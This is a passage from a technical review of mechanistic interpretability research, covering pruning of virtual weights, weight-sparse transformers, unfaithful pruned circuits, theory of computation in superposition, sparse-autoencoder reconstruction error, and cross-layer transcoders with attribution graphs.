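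In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful. In each of the six groups of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights included both helpful and harmful ones, and no natural gap separated effective weights from ineffective ones.

For closure, whether a weight is effective matters more than whether it is helpful. A rule that predicts the network's next state can leave out ineffective weights but must include effective ones, even if they are harmful, because the harm is part of what the network does.

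### How many weights can go

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text in nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

| Share of weights kept | Approximate number kept | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

These increases in loss are small. Uniform guessing among the 4,096 tokens has a loss of 8.32 nats and the trained model has a loss of 3.38, so even the last row loses only about 1.4% of the model's improvement over guessing. But 50 million weights is about 17 times the number of original parameters. When the team kept only 1% of all the weights, roughly the original number of parameters, the model performed much worse.

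To see whether a better filter might do more, the team estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights and found that 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness. Tens of percent were still helpful when they counted only weights whose helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from zero, which would mean tens of millions of helpful weights in a one-layer model. They concluded that the main limit is the basis, the set of tokens and features that the weights connect, and that other ways of ranking the weights are unlikely to do much better.

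A poor basis can create many helpful weights. Suppose 1,000 tokens end words, and each makes the same 1,000 word-starting tokens more likely. Connecting the tokens directly takes a million weights, all of them helpful. An intermediate feature for "a word has just ended" would reduce this to 2,000 weights.

About 13% of the sampled weights had no effect, and the rest were split almost evenly between helpful and harmful, with most values close to zero. The 47.6% figure therefore does not mean that nearly half the weights are important. The team estimates that 2.43% of the weights (about 8 million) provide 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% provide 99%. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so they do not show how well a model with only those weights would work. Arora and colleagues' toy results suggest that a filter trained on joint removals might do better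 than one based on single weights, but nobody has shown this for Turner and colleagues' model.

### What this means for a sparse rule

The pruning results suggest that a rule can drop most connections between features and still predict the output well, but is still far from simple. If the surviving 15% were spread evenly, each logit would have direct connections from about 770 tokens and positions. But on any one input, only one current token and one position contribute through the direct path. The part of the rule that applies to a single case can therefore be short even when the whole rule is very long, which is why Olah and colleagues had turned to attribution graphs that explain one prompt at a time.

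The experiment also does not fully test closure. The team kept the transcoder's error in the calculation throughout, and the features alone do not provide that error. The team also measured the loss, which may not reflect changes in the output that the KL divergence would.

A weight that has no effect on ordinary text may not stay harmless. Turner and colleagues note that in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connect features that never fire together across millions of tokens. A rule that omits those weights would be just as accurate on such text, but a missing weight could matter if someone activated both features artificially or an unusual input did so. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a network fail. They still think alignment research can probably ignore interference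 weights, but they say this view needs serious scrutiny.

### Training for sparse connections

Researchers can train a network to have few connections instead of looking for a sparse rule in a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, do this by setting all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A sparse model can be much wider than a dense one with the same number of nonzero weights, so it has less need to represent several concepts in the same place.

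Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze every neuron and channel outside it at its average value. At the same loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in comparable ordinary models.

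The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP computes one signal for the presence of a quotation mark and another for its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even someone who did not know the task might be able to trace it.

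Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a bracket signal over the text so far. This suggested that a long list would dilute the signal, and the full model did begin to close nested lists incorrectly as they grew longer. The small circuit thus predicted behaviour outside the examples used to find it, which is stronger evidence than a good score on those examples.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps between their activations, so that the sparse model could help explain the ordinary one, but the results are preliminary.

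Most individual weights are hard to explain simply, even in sparse models. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write short descriptions of when each weight matters, then tested the descriptions on new text. The descriptions were reliable for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones.

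Another method leaves the original model unchanged and trains a sparsely connected description of it. The blog post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* learns a mask that switches each virtual weight on or off for all inputs, with a penalty for every connection left on. Because the dictionaries and the mask train together, the basis can change to reduce the number of connections, but it did not always do so. One feature, which fires on capitalised words after "of", still had 169 incoming connections. Most of these seemed to come from features for "of" in different contexts, and a single "of" feature might have replaced them.

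### Small circuits that mislead

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the weight-sparse experiments on two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable, but several did not match what the full model was doing.

One test used a nonsensical task in which the circuit had to follow a sentence opening such as "when rita went to the woods" with "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned it. The sensible version, which asks for "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore create a behaviour as well as reveal one the network already had.

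In another test, the model had to predict the final pronoun in sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two names had different genders. On those sentences, a circuit can get the pronoun right by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right 89% of the time when the names had different genders and 81% of the time when they had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second strategy. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those found a circuit that used the second strategy and failed almost completely on same-gender names.

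Some nodes also changed their role. In one pruned circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence did not. The circuit gave the right output even though its intermediate state was wrong. Testing the final answer missed this mismatch, which a two-route test at that layer would have exposed.

These results count against the pruning method, but Drori does not take them as evidence against sparse training itself. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which might give larger but more faithful circuits. Turner and colleagues' filter is less exposed to the problem because it ranks weights by a fixed formula instead of searching for the deletions that give the best loss. Arora and colleagues' learned ranking optimises the loss directly, so it needs the same scrutiny.

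A comment on Drori's post suggests a stricter test of whether a circuit determines the output. Deleting everything outside a circuit allows the search to choose deletions whose effects happen to cancel. In the stricter test, an adversary looks for the combination of deleted parts that does the most damage when restored. If the circuit determines the output, no combination should make much difference. The adversary needs some limits, because otherwise it could exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit.

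## Computing with superposed features over many layers

A rule that accurately predicts the next layer's features may still fail over twenty layers, because each layer's errors become part of the next layer's input. Whether the errors stay small depends on what the network does with its features. The number of features a network can store in superposition grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, but far fewer fit if the network also computes with them, because later layers must be able to use every intermediate result.

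A network performs computation in superposition when it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, which is possible only if few of those functions matter on any one input. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that a toy network could compute absolute values this way in a single layer, but computing in superposition over several consecutive layers is harder.

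### Many ANDs from few neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) works out a simple case in full. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), only a few are on at once, and the network has to compute the logical AND of every pair. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair to compute $\text{ReLU}(x_i + x_j - 1)$, which is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features, that takes 499,500 neurons.

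Their construction shares neurons between pairs of features. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features, counts how many are on, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it outputs zero unless at least two features in its subset are on. The AND of features $i$ and $j$ is then the average output of all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

Suppose, for example, that there are 40,000 neurons and each reads any given feature with probability 0.05. A neuron then reads about 50 of the 1,000 features, and each pair of features has about 100 neurons in common. The typical readings for the pair $i$ and $j$ are as follows:

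| Features that are on | Correct AND | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| $i$ and $j$ | 1 | 1 |
| $i$, $j$ and one other | 1 | 1.05 |
| $i$ and one other | 0 | 0.05 |
| two others | 0 | 0.0025 |

The threshold removes all interference at neurons whose subsets contain only one active feature. Some interference remains at neurons whose subsets contain another active feature, but these are only about 5% of the pair's neurons, and averaging reduces their effect. Because the subsets are random, some pairs have larger errors.

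With the best subset size, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ neurons and depends only logarithmically on the number of features. The same 40,000 neurons could compute the roughly 50 million ANDs of 10,000 features with the same typical errors. If the input features are in superposition, the network must first read them from a shorter vector, which adds more error. It then needs more neurons, roughly $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2$ for $m$ features and a maximum error of $\varepsilon$.

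Hänni and colleagues also prove that, in a wide enough layer with random weights, one can almost always recover the AND of any pair of features from a weighted sum of the neurons. A researcher could therefore find a direction for "A and B" in a network that never learned to use it. Hänni and colleagues warn that some of the features an SAE finds may likewise play no part in the model's computation.

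### How many features a layer can compute

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) considers a network design that must be able to compute any list of ANDs, given the right weights, rather than the one fixed task of computing the AND of every pair. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must contain enough information to identify the list.

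For example, a network might compute a list of 10,000 ANDs, each of two features chosen from 1,000. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so each AND takes about 19 bits to specify and the whole list takes about 190,000 bits. At 8 bits per weight, the network needs at least 24,000 weights. If these form a single square matrix, the layer has at least 154 neurons. This is far fewer than one neuron per AND, but the bound rules out an exponential reduction in neurons.

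| Task, for $M$ features | Neurons, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|
| Store them | $\log M$ |
| Compute any chosen list of ANDs: lower bound | $\sqrt{M \log M}$ |
| Compute the list exactly: Adler and Shavit's construction | $\sqrt{M}\,\log M$ |
| Compute many layers of logic: Hänni and colleagues' construction | $M^{2/3}$ times powers of $\log M$ |
| Compute each AND with its own neuron | $M$ |

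The lower bound means that $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features. It applies to any activation function and any pattern of connections, and Adler and Shavit prove that it still holds if the network is allowed to make errors on some inputs.

Their own construction comes close to the bound and makes no errors, so it can run through any number of layers. Where each input affects only a few outputs, it sends the inputs through small, overlapping groups of neurons assigned to those outputs. But the construction assumes that only a small, fixed number of inputs are active. For $v$ active inputs, the required network size includes a factor of $v\,2^v$, which is 8 for two inputs, 10,240 for ten, and about $4 \times 10^{40}$ for the 128 active features of the transcoders described earlier. The construction proves that exact computation in superposition is possible, but a language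 model would need some other method.

### How errors grow with depth

Suppose each layer adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every feature reading. If later layers pass the noise on unchanged, the variances add, so the standard deviation after $L$ layers is $0.05\sqrt{L}$. After 100 layers it is 0.5, and many features that are off will read as on. If each layer also doubles the noise it receives, the noise's standard deviation exceeds a signal of 1 by the sixth layer.

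A threshold can stop this growth by restoring the correct values. Hänni and colleagues use the function

$$R(x) = 3\,\big[\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac13) - \text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac23)\big],$$

which turns anything below 1/3 into exactly 0 and anything above 2/3 into exactly 1. An error now has to exceed 1/3 within a single layer to survive. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, that is 6.7 standard deviations. A network with 16,000 features and 100 layers would let an error through on only about one input in 50,000. If the noise were 0.1 instead, about seven errors would get through in every layer.

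Restoring values also keeps the feature level closed. Two inputs can turn on the same features at one layer but leave different noise in the activation. If that noise affects later layers, the active features are not enough to predict what happens next, and knowing earlier features may improve the prediction. Restoring the values removes the difference in noise, so a rule such as "this feature is on if those two were" holds except for the rare failures.

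In superposition, the network cannot give every feature its own threshold, because there are too few neurons. Hänni and colleagues' correction layer writes each feature to a random set of neurons with random signs, rounds every *neuron* to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2, and reads the features back. With $s$ features active at once, each neuron receives the reading errors of about $m/\sqrt{sn}$ features. Because of the random signs, these errors partly cancel, and the reset works if

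$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sqrt{s n}}}\ \ll\ \frac13 .$$

For example, errors of 0.01 from 100 features add up to about 0.1, which rounding removes. Errors of the same size from 2,500 features add up to about 0.5, so the neuron often rounds to the wrong number.

The same condition explains the $2/3$ in the table. A layer of ANDs leaves errors of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$. Substituting this for $\varepsilon$, with $s$ fixed, gives $m < n^{3/2}$, or $n > m^{2/3}$. Hänni and colleagues put a correction layer after each layer of logic, which doubles the depth but lets the network compute over very many layers.

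Resetting also requires features to be sparse enough that active ones rarely collide on the same neuron, and the correct values must be known in advance and well separated. Rounding can return an inactive feature to zero, but it cannot correct a strength of 0.75 that should have been 0.7. Features with continuous strengths, like those in SAEs and transcoders, therefore keep some noise while active. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only on-off features.

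Heimersheim and Mendel found in 2023 that small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small barely affected its output. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence that language models correct errors.

### Small circuits inside a larger network

Most computations in a language model are more complicated than one AND. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) asked how many small networks can share one large network if only a few are active on any input. They concluded that the limit depends on the small networks' total number of parameters, not their number of neurons. But some of the mathematics was wrong, because noise in their construction grew too much from layer to layer.

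Linsefors and Bushnaq repaired it in *Circuits in Superposition 2*. Their large network has $n$ neurons per layer and contains $T$ small circuits, each $w$ neurons wide, of which at most $z$ are active. They copy each circuit neuron onto several neurons of the large network and read it back by averaging the copies. They arrange the copies so that corresponding neurons of any two circuits share at most one neuron of the large network.

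The noise takes two steps to become serious. Active circuits share neurons with inactive ones, so some of their signal leaks across. In the next layer, the inactive circuits' weights pass the leaked signal back to the active ones. Those weights are always present, whether or not their circuits are in use, so all $T$ circuits contribute. From layer $l = 2$ onwards, the typical error on an active circuit is about

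$$\sqrt{(l-1)\,\frac{z\,T\,w^2}{n^2}} .$$

The flat part of the ReLU resets noise on inactive circuits at every layer, so it doesn't accumulate, but noise on active circuits does. Without suppression, the error would be multiplied by about $\sqrt{Tw/n}$ at each layer, which is more than 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the network. With suppression, and allowing for worst cases, the network can hold roughly $n^2/(z^2w^2)$ circuits, up to logarithmic factors.

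The construction leaves most neurons at zero, whereas the MLP neurons of GPT-2 are active about 20% of the time. Linsefors and Bushnaq reply that two active neurons can also combine into a step that is flat at both ends. They still expect each circuit to use only a small share of the neurons, because any neuron that passes signal also passes noise.

### A hand-coded test

In *Rotations in Superposition*, the same researchers tested the theory by setting a network's weights by hand. Each circuit had four neurons and rotated a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle at every layer if an on-off indicator was 1. Two of the four neurons only reset the indicator, so that values below 0.25 counted as off and those above 0.75 as on. The researchers fitted 557 circuits into a network 1,000 neurons wide, which could have held 250 without superposition.

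With one circuit active, the average error for four of the five rotations was lower than guessing the mean would give. With more circuits active, this was true for three rotations. Every circuit beat that baseline for only two rotations when one circuit was active, and for only one when two were active. With three active, at least one circuit failed to beat it even at the first rotation.

Errors also grew faster than the theory predicted. Once the error on an indicator passed 0.25, the reset no longer removed it. An inactive circuit could then switch on neurons that should have stayed off, and these let through more noise, which switched on more neurons. Linsefors and Bushnaq call this failure a "seizure". It breaks closure because the output ends up depending on tiny differences that a list of active circuits leaves out.

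Their predictions were accurate only while $Tw^2/n^2$ stayed below about 0.004. For four-neuron circuits in a network of 1,000 neurons, that allows 250 circuits, as many as would fit without sharing neurons. If the same limit held at 10,000 neurons, it would allow 25,000 circuits, where 2,500 would fit without sharing. The quadratic formula may therefore be right for very wide networks and still add little capacity in narrow ones. The limit also applies to one general-purpose method, and a reader's comment on the post reports a different construction that makes no errors when only one circuit is active.

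### Do trained networks do this?

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In a well-known toy model, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLU functions. Its loss was lower than if it had computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest, which seemed to show that training does find such weights.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) traces this advantage to the training set-up, in which a noisy residual stream added an unintended mixture of the inputs to the ReLU targets. The advantage grew with the size of the mixture and vanished when the researchers removed it. The network had apparently gained by fitting the mixture, not by computing extra functions.

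Other toy networks do seem to compute in superposition. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* describes a trained network that solved the all-pairs AND task. Its solution was dense, with every neuron contributing to every output, whereas Hänni and colleagues' construction uses sparse subsets of neurons. In *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models*, a network trained to recognise valid pairs of first and last names partly used the same mechanism as a hand-built one.

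The dense solution may depend on the network having only one layer of computation. Noise from inactive circuits first reaches active ones in layer 2, so a one-layer network doesn't have to suppress it. In preliminary experiments, Linsefors found that one-layer networks connected their circuits sparsely to neurons only when noise was added to the inputs to imitate a later layer. A one-layer toy model can therefore be a poor guide to whether features stay predictable in a deep network.

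### Linsefors's case against superposition in MLP neurons

*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that well-trained transformers with no capacity to spare compress features in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Superposition in both places would cause too much noise, and correcting it would probably not be worthwhile. The residual stream also needs compression much more than the neurons do. Finally, VPD, a method that splits a network's weights into components, finds fewer active components in MLPs than there are neurons.

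The rotation experiment supports the claim about noise, but only for many independent circuits that run through several layers of a fairly narrow network. The theory permits much more sharing at greater widths, and errors have little chance to accumulate in a circuit with one or two steps. The seriousness of the noise in a real model therefore depends on how deep and how independent its circuits are.

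The claim that the residual stream needs superposition more than the MLPs do is well supported, because the stream is narrower and carries the outputs of all the earlier layers. But this doesn't show that the MLPs don't need superposition at all. Even if Linsefors were right that they don't, interference would remain a problem, because every MLP neuron reads from the residual stream, where features are superposed.

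In the known constructions, correction takes up either half of the layers, as in Hänni and colleagues' work, or half of the neurons, as in the rotation circuits. A trained network might devote less capacity to correction by using the same neurons to compute and correct, and the plateaus in GPT-2 small suggest that some correction may occur. Whether correction is worth the capacity it uses depends on how much each additional circuit would lower the model's loss, and the constructions don't provide an estimate of this.

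The component count is the most direct evidence, and Bushnaq reports a similar early impression from decomposing the weights of GPT-2 small. But a low count could also mean that the method missed rare components or merged several into one. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This fits Linsefors's view but doesn't rule out superposition, because superposition relies on the functions that share a neuron rarely being active together.

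It is still unclear how models remember more facts than they have neurons. *Rotations in Superposition* suggests that many facts do not need separate circuits. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "the capital of France is Paris" have the same answer, so one set of neurons could produce "Paris" for both. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, show that facts can share neurons much more extensively. They calculate an MLP's weights directly, without training, so that it stores facts at the highest rate that information theory allows and works inside a transformer block. But looking up a fact in one MLP is a single step, so this result does not show that a network could carry out as many independent computations over many layers.

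## Reconstruction error and features missing from the dictionary

Interference and accumulated noise could spoil a feature-level rule even with a perfect dictionary. Real dictionaries are also incomplete, and the part of each activation they don't reproduce, written $r$ earlier, violates closure most directly.

### Why a small error can matter

Dictionary training measures error by its squared length, which counts every direction equally, but the next layer may depend on some directions far more than others. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with variances of 99 and 1, and the next layer depends only on the second. A dictionary that reproduces only the first coordinate leaves just 1% of the variance unexplained, but its features are useless for predicting the next state. Reproducing only the second coordinate leaves 99% of the variance unexplained but can still allow exact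 prediction of the next state.

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstruction errors with random errors of the same size. Using about 2 million tokens of text, Gurnee replaced activations in the language model GPT-2 small with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original activations, then measured the KL divergence from the model's original predictions. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of only one token. Many reconstructions did no more damage than a typical random error, but others did far more.

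The comparison with random points made SAE errors look especially harmful, because a random error spreads evenly over all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, including many that matter little to the model. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) took the direction of each comparison error from the difference between two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. SAE errors were then generally about as harmful as the comparison errors, although the match varied considerably from layer to layer. Differences between pairs of real activations gave similar results.

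Gurnee's measurements are therefore still valid, but SAE errors no longer look unusually harmful. They do about as much damage as a typical difference between two activations, which on the linear view is a sum of feature directions. This weakens the case for closure, because it suggests that much of $r$ lies in directions that later layers respond to.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) suggests a smaller loss from reconstruction. The experiment moved an activation step by step towards a target and recorded where the model's output changed most steeply. On average, the steepest change came at about step 41 for both real activations and their reconstructions, and at about step 52 for random targets. Reconstructions therefore behave mostly like real activations, with a small systematic shift.

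Later work confirmed that squared error is a poor guide to what the network uses. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B and passed their combined output through a trained linear map. The resulting model had a lower KL divergence from the original than one built with transcoders, even though it left substantially more variance unexplained. Some of what transcoders reproduce therefore seems to make little difference to the model's predictions. Without the linear map, the neurons did worse on both measures.

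### What the error contains

If a dictionary lacks a feature that has its own direction, the reconstruction error contains that direction multiplied by the feature's strength. A linear function of the activation can often recover such an error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used this idea to study SAE errors in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000.

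The regressions explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the dictionary, and 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so one could use a small dictionary's errors to predict where a large one would do badly.

Engels and colleagues then split each error into a linear part, which the regression predicted, and a remainder, which they called nonlinear error. As dictionaries grew, with the number of active features held fixed, the linear part shrank, as it should if the new features were capturing what smaller dictionaries missed. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers they studied and fell somewhat in others. If this trend continues, bigger dictionaries alone will not eliminate the nonlinear error.

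The nonlinear part also looked less like a collection of missing features than the linear part did. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are modest. But each part raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise.

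The regressions use the full activation, so they do not show that a feature-level rule could correct for the error. Anyone with the full activation can calculate $r$ exactly by subtracting the reconstruction. Closure depends on how well the *features* predict $r$. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the SAE's reconstruction predicted 50% of the variance in the nonlinear error, but Engels and colleagues warn that this figure may be misleading because the reconstruction is part of the formula for nonlinear error.

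Linear predictions from reconstructions of the preceding attention output, MLP output and residual stream captured only about 6% to 10% of the total error. A rule that also used earlier features could therefore recover a little of what the current features omit, and a nonlinear rule might recover more.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports the idea that some linear error comes from missing features. It compares general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. The specialised SAEs left smaller errors on that text, and a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear. The general SAEs had apparently left out clinical features that a linear dictionary could represent. A specialised SAE only helps within its own subject, though, so describing the whole model would still require the features for everything else.

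Changing how the encoder finds feature strengths helps less. Engels and colleagues kept a dictionary's directions fixed and replaced its encoder with a step-by-step search for a better combination of those directions. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

Researchers can also adjust the model to suit the dictionary. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fine-tunes a language model around a trained SAE, which removes 30% to 55% of the extra loss from inserting the SAE. The features then describe the adapted model better, but a researcher who wants to explain the original model has to show that the adaptation did not change the mechanism of interest.

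### Loss recovered and equivalent compute

Many papers report the effect of reconstruction error as "loss recovered". This compares the loss with the SAE inserted, $L_{\text{SAE}}$, to the original loss and to the loss when the activation is all zeros:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

Setting an entire residual-stream activation to zero practically destroys the model's ability to predict, so the denominator is large and almost any working reconstruction scores high. If the original loss is 2.0 and the loss with zeros is 12.0, an SAE that raises the loss to 2.2 recovers 98%, and one that raises it to 2.4 recovers 96%.

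*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) proposes a different measure: how much training compute a weaker model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. Bushnaq has since urged other researchers to adopt it. The paper's largest SAE, with 16 million features, had a loss-recovered score of 98.2% in GPT-4, but inserting it raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. Bushnaq guessed that most published SAEs would score between 1% and 10% on the compute measure, or lower.

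The compute measure looks so much worse because each improvement in loss takes far more compute than the last. In the invented example, suppose cutting the compute to a tenth raises the loss by 0.2. The SAE with 98% loss recovered is then equivalent to using a tenth of the compute, and the one with 96% to using a hundredth. Both measures start from the same losses, but loss recovered compares the model running on SAE reconstructions with a model whose activations have been ablated, while the compute measure compares it with a smaller model that works.

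The second comparison, which converts loss into compute, is more informative for judging whether a dictionary captures what a capable model has learned. A small rise in loss can hide the disappearance of many rare skills, since each contributes little to the average. But a score of 10% does not mean that the dictionary contains 10% of the model's features. A large model with some corrupted activations may make quite different mistakes from a small model with the same loss. The conversion also requires a reliable curve relating compute to loss, which is hard to obtain for many models.

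### Replacing several layers

All these figures are for an SAE inserted at a single layer. A circuit description usually has to cover several layers, and the errors at different layers can interact. *ReSAE* tests this by replacing activations at four layers of Pythia-1.4B. Ordinary SAEs explained 82% to 90% of the variance in those activations, while SAEs trained only on what was new at each layer explained 78% to 86%.

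The new SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones but preserved the model's predictions better when every dictionary received the original activations. With 320 active features, they gave a loss of 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the intact model. In a harder test, each dictionary received activations that earlier replacements had altered, as it would if features had to predict features through the whole network. The new SAEs then did better than ordinary ones with 160 or 320 active features, but worse when very few features were active.

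With ordinary SAEs, replacing all four layers together increased the loss by much less than the sum of the four individual increases. This may be because the dictionaries discard much of the same information, so the sum counts that loss more than once.

### Cross-layer transcoders and the replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, went further and replaced every MLP in a language model. They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{\ell}$ lists the feature strengths at layer $\ell$ and $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream there,

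$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training is much like that of an ordinary transcoder, with the squared error summed over all layers.

In the full replacement model, these predictions replace all the MLP outputs. The original attention layers still run, but on the altered residual stream, and nothing corrects the transcoder's errors. Because no information from the original MLP neurons can enter, the model is an unusually direct test of whether features are enough. However, it tests only one set of features and rules, and another might do better.

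The team's largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features. Its replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. The team had selected prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easier tokens. But two models can have the same top token and still give very different probabilities to the others.

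The transcoder's average reconstruction error was only about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token, but errors of this size across 17 MLPs were evidently enough to change the top prediction about half the time. For the larger model Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, with 235 features active.

Per-layer transcoders, which predict only their own layer's output, gave a less accurate replacement model than cross-layer transcoders with the same total number of features, and their explanations were longer. When the model completed an analogy from Zagreb and Croatia to Copenhagen, the per-layer explanation contained a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer explanation replaced the chain with first-layer features that wrote directly to later layers. This is easier to read but may omit steps that the model takes, and *cross layer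 transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* argues that the sparsity penalty encourages such omissions.

Other groups have obtained similar results on open models. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the best cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small reached 59% token accuracy with 79 of its nearly 590,000 features active. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still put the agreement rate for complete replacement at about 50%.

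Narrower tests can give much higher figures. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters had the same top token as the original on 98.7% of prompts from its memory tasks. Such a figure is evidence about the features only if the replacement runs without error corrections, since adding them guarantees agreement. Even then, a dictionary that does well on one kind of prompt can fail on others.

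*DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] with transcoders and adds no error corrections. The generated images keep the original composition, object placement and general style, but differ in textures, small objects and sharp edges. In this model, the features seem to be nearly sufficient for the broad layout and less so for fine detail, a difference that a single closure score would hide.

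### Attribution graphs for one prompt

Because the full replacement model is often wrong, Ameisen and colleagues study individual prompts with a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction, and add these differences back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on every other token, and the scaling factors that normalise the model's activations.

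The local replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly, but only on the prompt it was built for. This match is not evidence that the features are complete. The output would match even if the transcoders had no features, because the error corrections would then contain the entire MLP outputs.

Freezing these quantities makes the direct effects between features linear, so the team can draw them as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the reconstruction errors and the possible next tokens. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value $a_s w_{s\to t}$, the strength of $s$ multiplied by the weight between them on this prompt. The total input to $t$, before its threshold, is

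$$h_t = \underbrace{\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}}_{\text{features}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k u_{k\to t}}_{\text{tokens}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_m v_{m\to t}}_{\text{error nodes}} ,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the contributions from tokens and error nodes.

For example, the 18-layer model completes the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for writing D, A and G in the right positions, and those raise the score of "DAG". A full graph can have millions of edges, so the team prunes it. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the explained share of the behaviour by 20%.

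### Where the omitted detail returns

The last sum in the equation is an unclosed term, meaning it depends on detail the features leave out. Calculating an error node requires running the original MLP with all its neurons. The graph has no edges into error nodes, so it cannot explain their values or predict them for another prompt.

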